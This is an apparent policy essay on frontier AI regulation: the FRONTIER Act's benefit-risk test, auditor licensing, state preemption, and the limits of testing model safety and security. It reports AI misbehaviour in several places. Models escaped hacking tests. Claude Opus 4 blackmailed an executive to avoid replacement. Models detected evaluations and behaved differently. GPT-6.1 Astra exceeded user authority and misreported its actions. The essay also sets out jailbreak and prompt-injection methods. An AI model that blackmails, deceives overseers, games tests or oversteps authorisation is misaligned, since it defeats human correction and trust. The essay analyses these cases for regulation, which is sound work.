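A practice can be common because it is cheap, easy to explain or already part of somebody's product, whether or not it prevents catastrophes. For frontier AI, there is little direct evidence about which practices do prevent them. If a law had required developers to contain hacking tests as well as the leading companies did, it would have based its standard on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even though there were escapes from both companies' tests.

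In addition to best practice, the Code requires developers to keep checking whether their safeguards work, test models in open-ended ways that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and tell the AI Office about each safeguard's limitations. They must also reassess their frameworks if an incident or near miss suggests that risks are no longer acceptable. This applies even when the incident involves a similar model from another company, so one developer's failure should lead others to question a practice they share.

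That makes untested practice less dangerous, but the standard no longer rests purely on practice, because a developer has to show that its measures are appropriate to the risk, and peers' use of them is only part of the argument. SB 813's deleted definition was similar but blunter, requiring both best practices and demonstrable outcomes. Until there is better evidence about outcomes, common practice seems more useful for deciding that a developer did too little than for deciding that it did enough. If four companies use an effective, affordable safeguard, the fifth should need a good reason for leaving it out, but even if all five used it, that would not make any of their models safe.

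### A standard that moves

Companies also object that they can't plan around a duty whose content keeps changing. A safeguard that was state of the art when a developer designed its model might be ordinary by the time of release. Even at a given moment, it can be unclear what "state of the art" means. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the Code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but said it did not believe the example was state of the art. A developer that followed the Code's headings carefully could therefore still fall short of that standard.

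In the Kalkar case, the German court held that some legal uncertainty is tolerable if the alternative is an impractical rule or no rule. In a later case on stored telecommunications data, it went further and required the legislature to provide for a security standard that continually incorporates new knowledge, according to headnotes in the German Law Archive. Where technology changes quickly and the possible harm is serious, a fixed rule also creates uncertainty, because nobody knows how long it will protect the public.

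But the nuclear operator applied for a licence and learned the authorities' view of its safety measures before running the reactor. An AI developer in Europe may release its model and learn only months later that the AI Office considers its measures inadequate. Developers can fairly complain about this, because fines can reach 3% of sales.

Fixed dates can remove much of the uncertainty without freezing the standard. The Code already requires a developer to finalise its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and to reassess it at least once a year. A legislature could add that regulators will judge each release by the state of the art on its release date, and give developers a set period afterwards to adopt important new safeguards. It could also require the regulator to publish examples of measures it considers sufficient or outdated.

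## How would the FRONTIER Act define an acceptable outcome?

State frontier AI laws leave each developer to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set a statutory test that a frontier model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would apply the test to the largest developers. A developer whose model failed would not automatically have to withdraw it or pay a fine.

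### Benefits against catastrophes

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and magnitude of both.

The simplest way to do this is with expected values. An assessor multiplies each possible benefit by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected benefit, B. If the model could cause one kind of catastrophe, with probability p and a loss of L, it passes when:

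B > p × L

If it could cause several kinds, the assessor adds up p × L for each. The bill doesn't require this calculation, and an IVO could give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

The risk side of the comparison covers only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's law does. It uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage but adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. Ordinary scams and harm to a single user don't count.

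Benefits have no such limits, because the bill doesn't define them. A developer could count medical discoveries, time saved in offices and perhaps its own profits. It is also unclear whether an IVO should count benefits that people could get from a rival's model anyway. That choice could change the result a great deal, since frontier models can be used for many of the same tasks.

### A break-even probability

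Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion but might help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The bill does not set a dollar value on a death. American agencies often value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $10 trillion.

The break-even probability is $200 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 2%. At a 1% probability the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. At 3% it is $300 billion and the model fails.

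| Expected benefit | Possible loss | Model passes if the probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $10 trillion | 2% |
| $50 billion | $10 trillion | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 10% |
| $200 billion | $1 trillion | 20% |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | Any probability, even 100% |
| $200 billion | $80 quadrillion (everyone alive, at $10 million each) | 0.00025%, or 1 in 400,000 |

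The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on which catastrophe the assessor considers. A $2 billion cyberattack is a catastrophe under the bill, but a model with large enough benefits would pass even if it were certain to cause one. If the assessor takes human extinction seriously, the same model could fail because of a risk far too small to measure.

The bill also doesn't specify the period over which to compare risks and benefits. If the risk is 1% a year and people use the model for five years, the total risk is about 4.9%. An assessor who compared five years of benefits with one year of risk could pass a model that should fail.

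Rival models can also each pass when their combined expected losses exceed their combined benefits. Suppose five models each have a 1% risk of causing the pandemic, and an assessor credits each with $200 billion of benefits. All five pass, because each model's expected loss is only $100 billion. But if they mostly do the same work, their combined benefit might be only $300 billion, while their expected losses add up to $500 billion.

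### Cheap safeguards

The test considers a model's total benefits and total risk. It doesn't ask whether one more safeguard would be worth its cost.

Suppose the model in the example starts with a 3% risk and the developer adds a filter that halves it to 1.5%. The expected loss falls to $150 billion, so the model now passes. A second safeguard, costing $100 million, would cut the risk to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected loss by another $100 billion, a thousand times what the safeguard costs, but the model passes without it.

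Learned Hand's negligence formula would require the second safeguard, because it compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents. The German court in the Kalkar case also wanted the probability of an accident to be as low as possible. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, a developer could make a failing model acceptable by finding more uses for it. With a 3% risk and no filter, the model would pass if its expected benefits rose from $200 billion to $350 billion.

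Congress could fix this by adding a second condition requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. This condition would use the same estimates as the existing test, so it would be no harder to apply.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

A model often endangers people who don't benefit from it. Its users and the developer's shareholders would share the $200 billion, while a pandemic would also kill people who had never used the model, many of them outside the United States. Economists call this kind of test a Kaldor–Hicks test, which is met if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so.

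Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects to make $40 billion from a model that has a 3% risk of causing a $10 trillion loss. The developer could pay for at most a tenth of that loss before going bankrupt, so its own expected loss is only $30 billion. Releasing the model is therefore profitable for the company, even though the expected loss to everyone is $300 billion.

This is a good argument for having a public test at all, since the developer's interests favor the wrong decision. But it also means passing the test doesn't make the arrangement fair to people who bear the risk and get little in return.

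### Three tiers of developer

The bill's duties accumulate as developers get bigger. Both revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, including affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
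| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain an IVO to assess whether the developer's measures are adequate |

The spending thresholds are useful because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a framework under the bill, but would be too small to need one under California law.

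The compliance audit is similar to Illinois's. Only the very large developers need an adequacy assessment, in which an IVO applies the benefit-risk test to the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its response to the risks it finds. The assessment covers both models that the developer sells and those it uses only internally. A developer with $4 billion in revenue would not need one, regardless of how dangerous its model was.

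A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. In principle, this would prevent a developer from satisfying the law with a vague or very weak plan. But the drafting is slightly loose, because the section that sets the fines for bad frameworks doesn't mention these requirements, although the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists conforming to them as a duty.

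### Licensing an IVO

An applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, as under California's new law, but the federal bill gives every IVO the same target. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

An IVO can recommend changes but can't make a developer adopt them, so the Under Secretary would probably have to read "ensure" as requiring a plan that would work if developers cooperated. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could stop applicants from competing to offer the easiest test.

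An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer simultaneously, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer version first. The steps after that are quick:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
- Within another 7 days, the IVO gives an opinion on whether this is adequate.
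- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion.

If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must submit a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for several reasons, such as a loss of independence, a misleading plan or methods that new technology has made obsolete. The most unusual reason is that models the IVO verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

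An exception protects IVOs whose good advice was ignored. Suppose an IVO reports that a model's safety filter works badly in less common languages and recommends a fix, but the developer ignores the recommendation. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that the fix would have been adequate and that the failure came from the developer's inaction rather than a flaw in its own work. Without the exception, IVOs would have a reason to avoid the riskiest developers, who most need assessing, but the exception also gives them a reason to recommend every fix they can think of, in case one turns out to matter.

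It may be hard to know when a model has failed. A model with a 1% risk of causing the pandemic passes the example's test, and a pandemic wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. A model with a 3% risk fails, even though it would cause no pandemic 97 times out of 100. The Under Secretary would therefore have to re-examine the IVO's estimate, and would probably do so mostly after a disaster or a near miss.

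The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A careless IVO could lose its business but would not have to compensate victims. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

### When a model fails the test

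The bill does not make it a violation for a developer's model to fail. A very large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't hire an IVO, refuses it access, hides the IVO's report or misleads the government in its response. Each day counts as a separate violation, so one lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. But if the IVO finds that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the developer can apparently avoid a fine by publishing that finding and replying that it intends to change nothing.

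One clause might allow the Under Secretary to close this gap. It calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A regulator could read this as a power to order developers to fix their models. But the clause appears in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, so a court might decide it covers only corrective action by an IVO.

In extreme cases the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An IVO would have to refer a failing model to the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order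 could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Emergency orders don't depend on the benefit-risk test. The Secretary only needs to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is very broad if read literally, because a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model with a 1% chance of causing a pandemic would therefore pose a present catastrophic risk, even if its benefits outweighed that risk. The clause on referrals suggests a narrower reading, because it implies that only some failing models pose an imminent danger.

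On the narrower reading, the bill defines an acceptable outcome but does not quite require developers to achieve it. If a model's risks clearly outweighed its benefits but no disaster seemed close, the IVO would say so, and the developer could carry on. The main consequences would be bad publicity and useful evidence for anyone who later sued.

### Is this a good test?

A test that weighs benefits against risks can allow very large risks. At the break-even point in the pandemic example, the law would accept a 2% chance of a million deaths in return for $200 billion. That is 20,000 deaths on average, a risk most people would not accept from a new factory with the same benefit.

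Some weighing of benefits against risks is unavoidable, though. A law that banned every model with any material chance of causing a catastrophe might ban most frontier models, including some that could help to develop vaccines or find security flaws before criminals do. New York's deleted ban on "unreasonable" risk would also have required somebody to weigh benefits, but it didn't mention them. The FRONTIER Act at least makes the trade-off explicit. But the need to weigh benefits doesn't justify letting a developer omit a cheap safeguard because its model is useful, and allowing this seems to be the definition's clearest mistake.

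The probabilities are also largely guesses. Suppose three competent teams put the chance of the pandemic at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The expected losses are $10 billion, $100 billion and $500 billion, so the model passes under the first two estimates and fails under the third. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of a federal plan from OpenAI, saying that its most important requirements relied on methods that do not yet exist.

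An assessor doesn't always need a precise figure. If every plausible estimate for a weaker model is between 0.001% and 0.1%, the model passes in this example whichever estimate is right. The hard cases are those where the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and these are likely to include the most capable models. The phrase "adequate to ensure" suggests that the model should then fail, because passing on two estimates out of three doesn't ensure an acceptable outcome. But the bill doesn't specify how confident an IVO must be, and a less cautious IVO could use the middle estimate.

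The best argument for the benefit-risk test is that it can outlast any technical rule. A limit on how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers would not cover a model that breaks out of its test environment and hacks another company. The benefit-risk test would cover both, and would still apply if a future model created a danger nobody had thought of in 2026. IVOs would have to update their methods or lose their licences.

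Because of that flexibility, a developer can't work out from the statute whether its model is acceptable. Governor Hochul made much the same complaint about New York's original bill. The FRONTIER Act improves on "unreasonable" by specifying what an assessor would compare, but the IVO would supply the numbers that determine the result.

### Replacing the state laws

The bill would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The sponsors clearly meant to include SB 53, although California could argue that it isn't "new" because it took effect in January 2026.

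States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's public nuisance case against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases. California's IVO law might also survive, because it doesn't require developers to do anything.

For the largest developers, the federal rules would mostly be stricter than the state laws. They would add the adequacy assessment, daily fines and a duty to report any "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape under that wording, but it is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers who broke the rules.

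Some other developers would have fewer duties than they do now. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years must publish and follow a framework under SB 53. The federal bill would not require this, because the developer's spending is below $1 billion. The preemption clause has no size threshold, so no state could require it either.

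The bill also sets no separate start date for preemption, so the states would apparently lose their powers as soon as it became law. Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and adequacy assessments could take longer, because the first are due a year after the government licenses an IVO that can take new clients. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

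### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed the benefit-risk test in early June, in a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft was much broader, with sections on job training, cybersecurity and research. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier AI part as a separate bill. They kept the definition of acceptable risk mitigation almost word for word but changed much of the surrounding provisions.

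| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an IVO** | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| **Who audits compliance** | The IVO | A third party, which need not be an IVO |
| **IVO whose good advice a developer ignores** | Could lose its licence | Can keep its licence |
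| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Emergency orders** | No | Yes |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | No |
| **Preemption** | Laws on model development, for three years | Three areas of catastrophic risk regulation, with no end date |

The draft also required IVOs to judge risk mitigation separately for each category of catastrophic risk, such as weapons and loss of control. The July bill dropped this requirement. Separate judgements would have stopped an IVO from overlooking a category, but they could also have been too lenient. If weapons, unsupervised crime and loss of control each carried an expected loss of $150 billion, a model with $200 billion of benefits would pass all three comparisons, even though its total expected loss was $450 billion.

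The July bill narrowed the scope of preemption but removed its time limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft would preempt laws "specifically regulating the development" of models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), these included a California law on disclosing training data, which the July bill would leave in place. The same document defended the three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged. Under the July bill, state laws would remain preempted even if Congress did nothing for ten years.

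The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill partly made both changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, was more precise about whistleblowers, noting that employees could report an incident confidentially, like any member of the public, but that the bill would not protect their jobs afterwards.

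The new regulator may be the weakest part of the bill. The draft gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Department of Commerce with a current budget of $15 million, and authorised $100 million a year for three years. The July bill gives the work to the new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the post appears only in a definition and that no section establishes an office. The bill also authorises no money for the office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. An underfunded office would have difficulty checking an IVO's estimate of a 1% risk, let alone correcting it.

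### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action as of early September. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

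On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The definition and thresholds could still change. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats are set to control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

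## Can safety, efficacy, reliability and security be demonstrated?

SB 813's deleted advanced tier required "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, efficacy, reliability and security, and the federal benefit-risk test would need even more precise evidence. Evaluators can already show how well a model does a defined task and how often it fails. Security is harder to demonstrate because it depends on who is attacking, and safety from catastrophe is harder still.

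### Efficacy and the drug trial

The pairing of safety and efficacy comes from drug regulation. From 1938, American law required makers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A maker now needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must support the effect the maker claims, under the conditions of use on the label.

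The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed the drugs it had cleared on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years. Most headaches pass without treatment, so a doctor who sees patients recover after taking a pill learns little about whether it works. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the pill or a dummy, then compare the two groups.

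Researchers can run similar trials on AI. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. AI coding tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

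Like a drug trial, a trial of a general-purpose model can use a comparison group, random assignment and a measure chosen in advance, and can test a claim about a particular use. For example, a developer could claim that its model helps junior lawyers find errors in contracts, and then test that claim.

A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer may change an AI model every few weeks, and the results of a trial strictly apply only to the version tested. American law partly addresses this problem for medical devices. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a device together with a plan for later changes, so the maker can update the device's software without a new application if it keeps to the plan. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to repeat a fixed set of tests after each update. This would suit small changes better than a new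 generation of models.

The label is a bigger difficulty, because people use the same frontier model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chest pain, and nobody can run a trial for every use. The model's efficacy is only meaningful for a particular task. Control groups are also becoming harder to find. When METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which biased the comparison.

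Developers more often report benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is easy to repeat after every update, but it measures what a model can answer rather than how much it helps anyone. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%, and developers could have met a statutory threshold of 95% only by cheating.

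### Reliability

A reliable model does a job properly nearly every time. Testers can demonstrate this by running the model many times on tasks that resemble real use and counting the failures.

Many well-known results measure what a model can do rather than whether it is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has models attempt attacks on simulated computer networks. *How good is Mythos?* describes a 32-step attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps in at least one of 10 attempts.

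Success at least once in several attempts is the right measure for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can keep trying until something works, but not for a tool that people depend on. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but only about a 1 in 170,000 chance of succeeding all ten times.

The length of the tasks an AI model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human nearly five hours. At an 80% success rate, which is still far too low for many jobs, the figure fell to 27 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but a law that used the word "reliable" would still have to specify a success rate.

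Average success rates also don't measure how bad the failures are. Two models may each fail 1% of the time, one by leaving a report unfinished and the other by deleting the customer's files. Because every copy of a model has the same flaws, the same mistake can occur in thousands of companies on the same day, whereas human employees mostly make different mistakes.

### Ten thousand clean tests

For dangerous failures, the important rates are very low, and testing runs into a simple statistical limit. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

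(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30 million |
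| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | up to 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | up to 1 |

A developer with 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion requests, though the true number might be zero. Popular AI services handle far more than a billion requests. If the testers see one failure in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.047%.

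The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the results count as only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.

Researchers can partly get around this by making stronger assumptions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, including prompts that had not yet produced one. The highest of these probabilities followed a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew, which let the researchers forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, such as 10 million requests from 10,000 tests. The forecast also assumes that future users will make the same sorts of requests as the testers, which is a poor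 assumption about attackers.

### Security against attackers who adapt

Testers usually measure a model's security by how often attacks succeed. The main attacks are jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 9,999 of 10,000 wordings, and the remaining wording always works. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a failure rate of 0.01%. An attacker instead tries variations, learns from each refusal, and eventually finds the one that works. If he posts it online, the success rate for everyone who reads the post is 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

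The rule of three does not hold for security, because each attempt depends on the previous ones and the mix of attempts changes as soon as somebody learns something. A model's failure rate against attackers depends on who they are, what they know and how much time they have.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

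A better measure is how much effort a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a whole range of dangerous requests, in this case about biology. Finding one took about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one. That is progress, and an assessor could write this measure into a standard. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and seven hours of expert work is a much smaller obstacle once attackers have AI agents that can do the work.

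### Safety and the missing catastrophe

Evaluators first test whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe, because no one can measure its safety by counting catastrophes. Developers' own policies rely on this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that they call for tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and for halting development or deployment if the safeguards aren't good enough. Bringing out full capabilities is essential because a dangerous model can look harmless when testers prompt it badly.

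The closest equivalent of a drug trial is a "threat simulation", as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it. Novices attempt a harmless imitation of the central steps of an attack, such as making a biological weapon. Only some have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups measures the extra danger the model creates.

Two such trials show that results can depend on what researchers measure. For Claude Opus 4's system card, a safety report that developers publish with a new model, Anthropic (2025) had small groups of people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together imitate the work of building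 a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

Under a statute that banned "significant" help with biological weapons, those models might have counted as dangerous on the first result and acceptable on the second. The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, because a written plan can contain mistakes that only show up in the lab. But it had too few successes to rule out a large effect. The researchers estimated that, for a typical task, AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Both trials tested 2025 models, which are much weaker than current ones.

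The most convincing evidence that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause harm, and frontier developers are losing that evidence. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Once a model has such abilities, its developer has to show that safeguards will stop misuse and that the model won't cause harm on its own. Both are hard to show, because attackers adapt to safeguards and the model may behave differently in a test than in use.

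### Models that recognise a test

Patients in a well-designed drug trial don't know whether they are receiving the real drug. AI evaluators similarly want to prevent models from detecting that they are being tested, but this is becoming harder.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

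A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers did not control what the model believed, so this is a correlation.

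Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, and tested it in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to show awareness of a test, and more common when they altered it to show none. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

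In a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute then replayed the scenario and found that newer models attacked less, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

If a model can distinguish tests from real use, 10,000 tests without a failure only put an upper bound on its estimated failure rate in situations that look like tests. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic or replay real conversations, but they can't be sure that the model mistook the test for real use, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

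### The bar that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these problems, test results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it tended not to check back for further directions.

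The bar worked as an outcome standard. OpenAI had presumably followed its usual procedures with this model, but those procedures did not count in the model's favour once the results were bad. The bar also covered behaviour that evaluators can observe in ordinary tasks, such as whether an agent did something it had no permission to do and whether its report matched the record of its actions. Both are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe.

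A legislator would find OpenAI's bar for releasing models harder to copy, because Jain's statement gave no figure for how often a model may exceed its authority. When OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, outsiders couldn't easily tell how much the model had improved or whether the bar had stayed the same. Jain also described the bar for models that reach users as "extremely high", which suggests a lower one for use inside the company. A lower internal bar would matter because the Hugging Face hack happened during internal testing. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, does include alignment tests for models that the company uses internally.

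OpenAI's written thresholds are also less definite than they sound. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model at the Critical level, even during development. An internal group recommends what is sufficient, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold when a model first gets near it, since it is then learning what the threshold means in practice, but it also has the most to gain from loosening the threshold at that point.

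OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the law and says that its internal practices sometimes go further than the law requires. If the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra is one of those practices, OpenAI could probably have lowered it without breaking the law.

### A yardstick that developers could game

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This might help developers agree on a common limit, which they would not exceed until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

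Perplexity comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

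Perplexity seems attractive as a legal metric because it is a single number that, unlike benchmark scores, doesn't reach a ceiling. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

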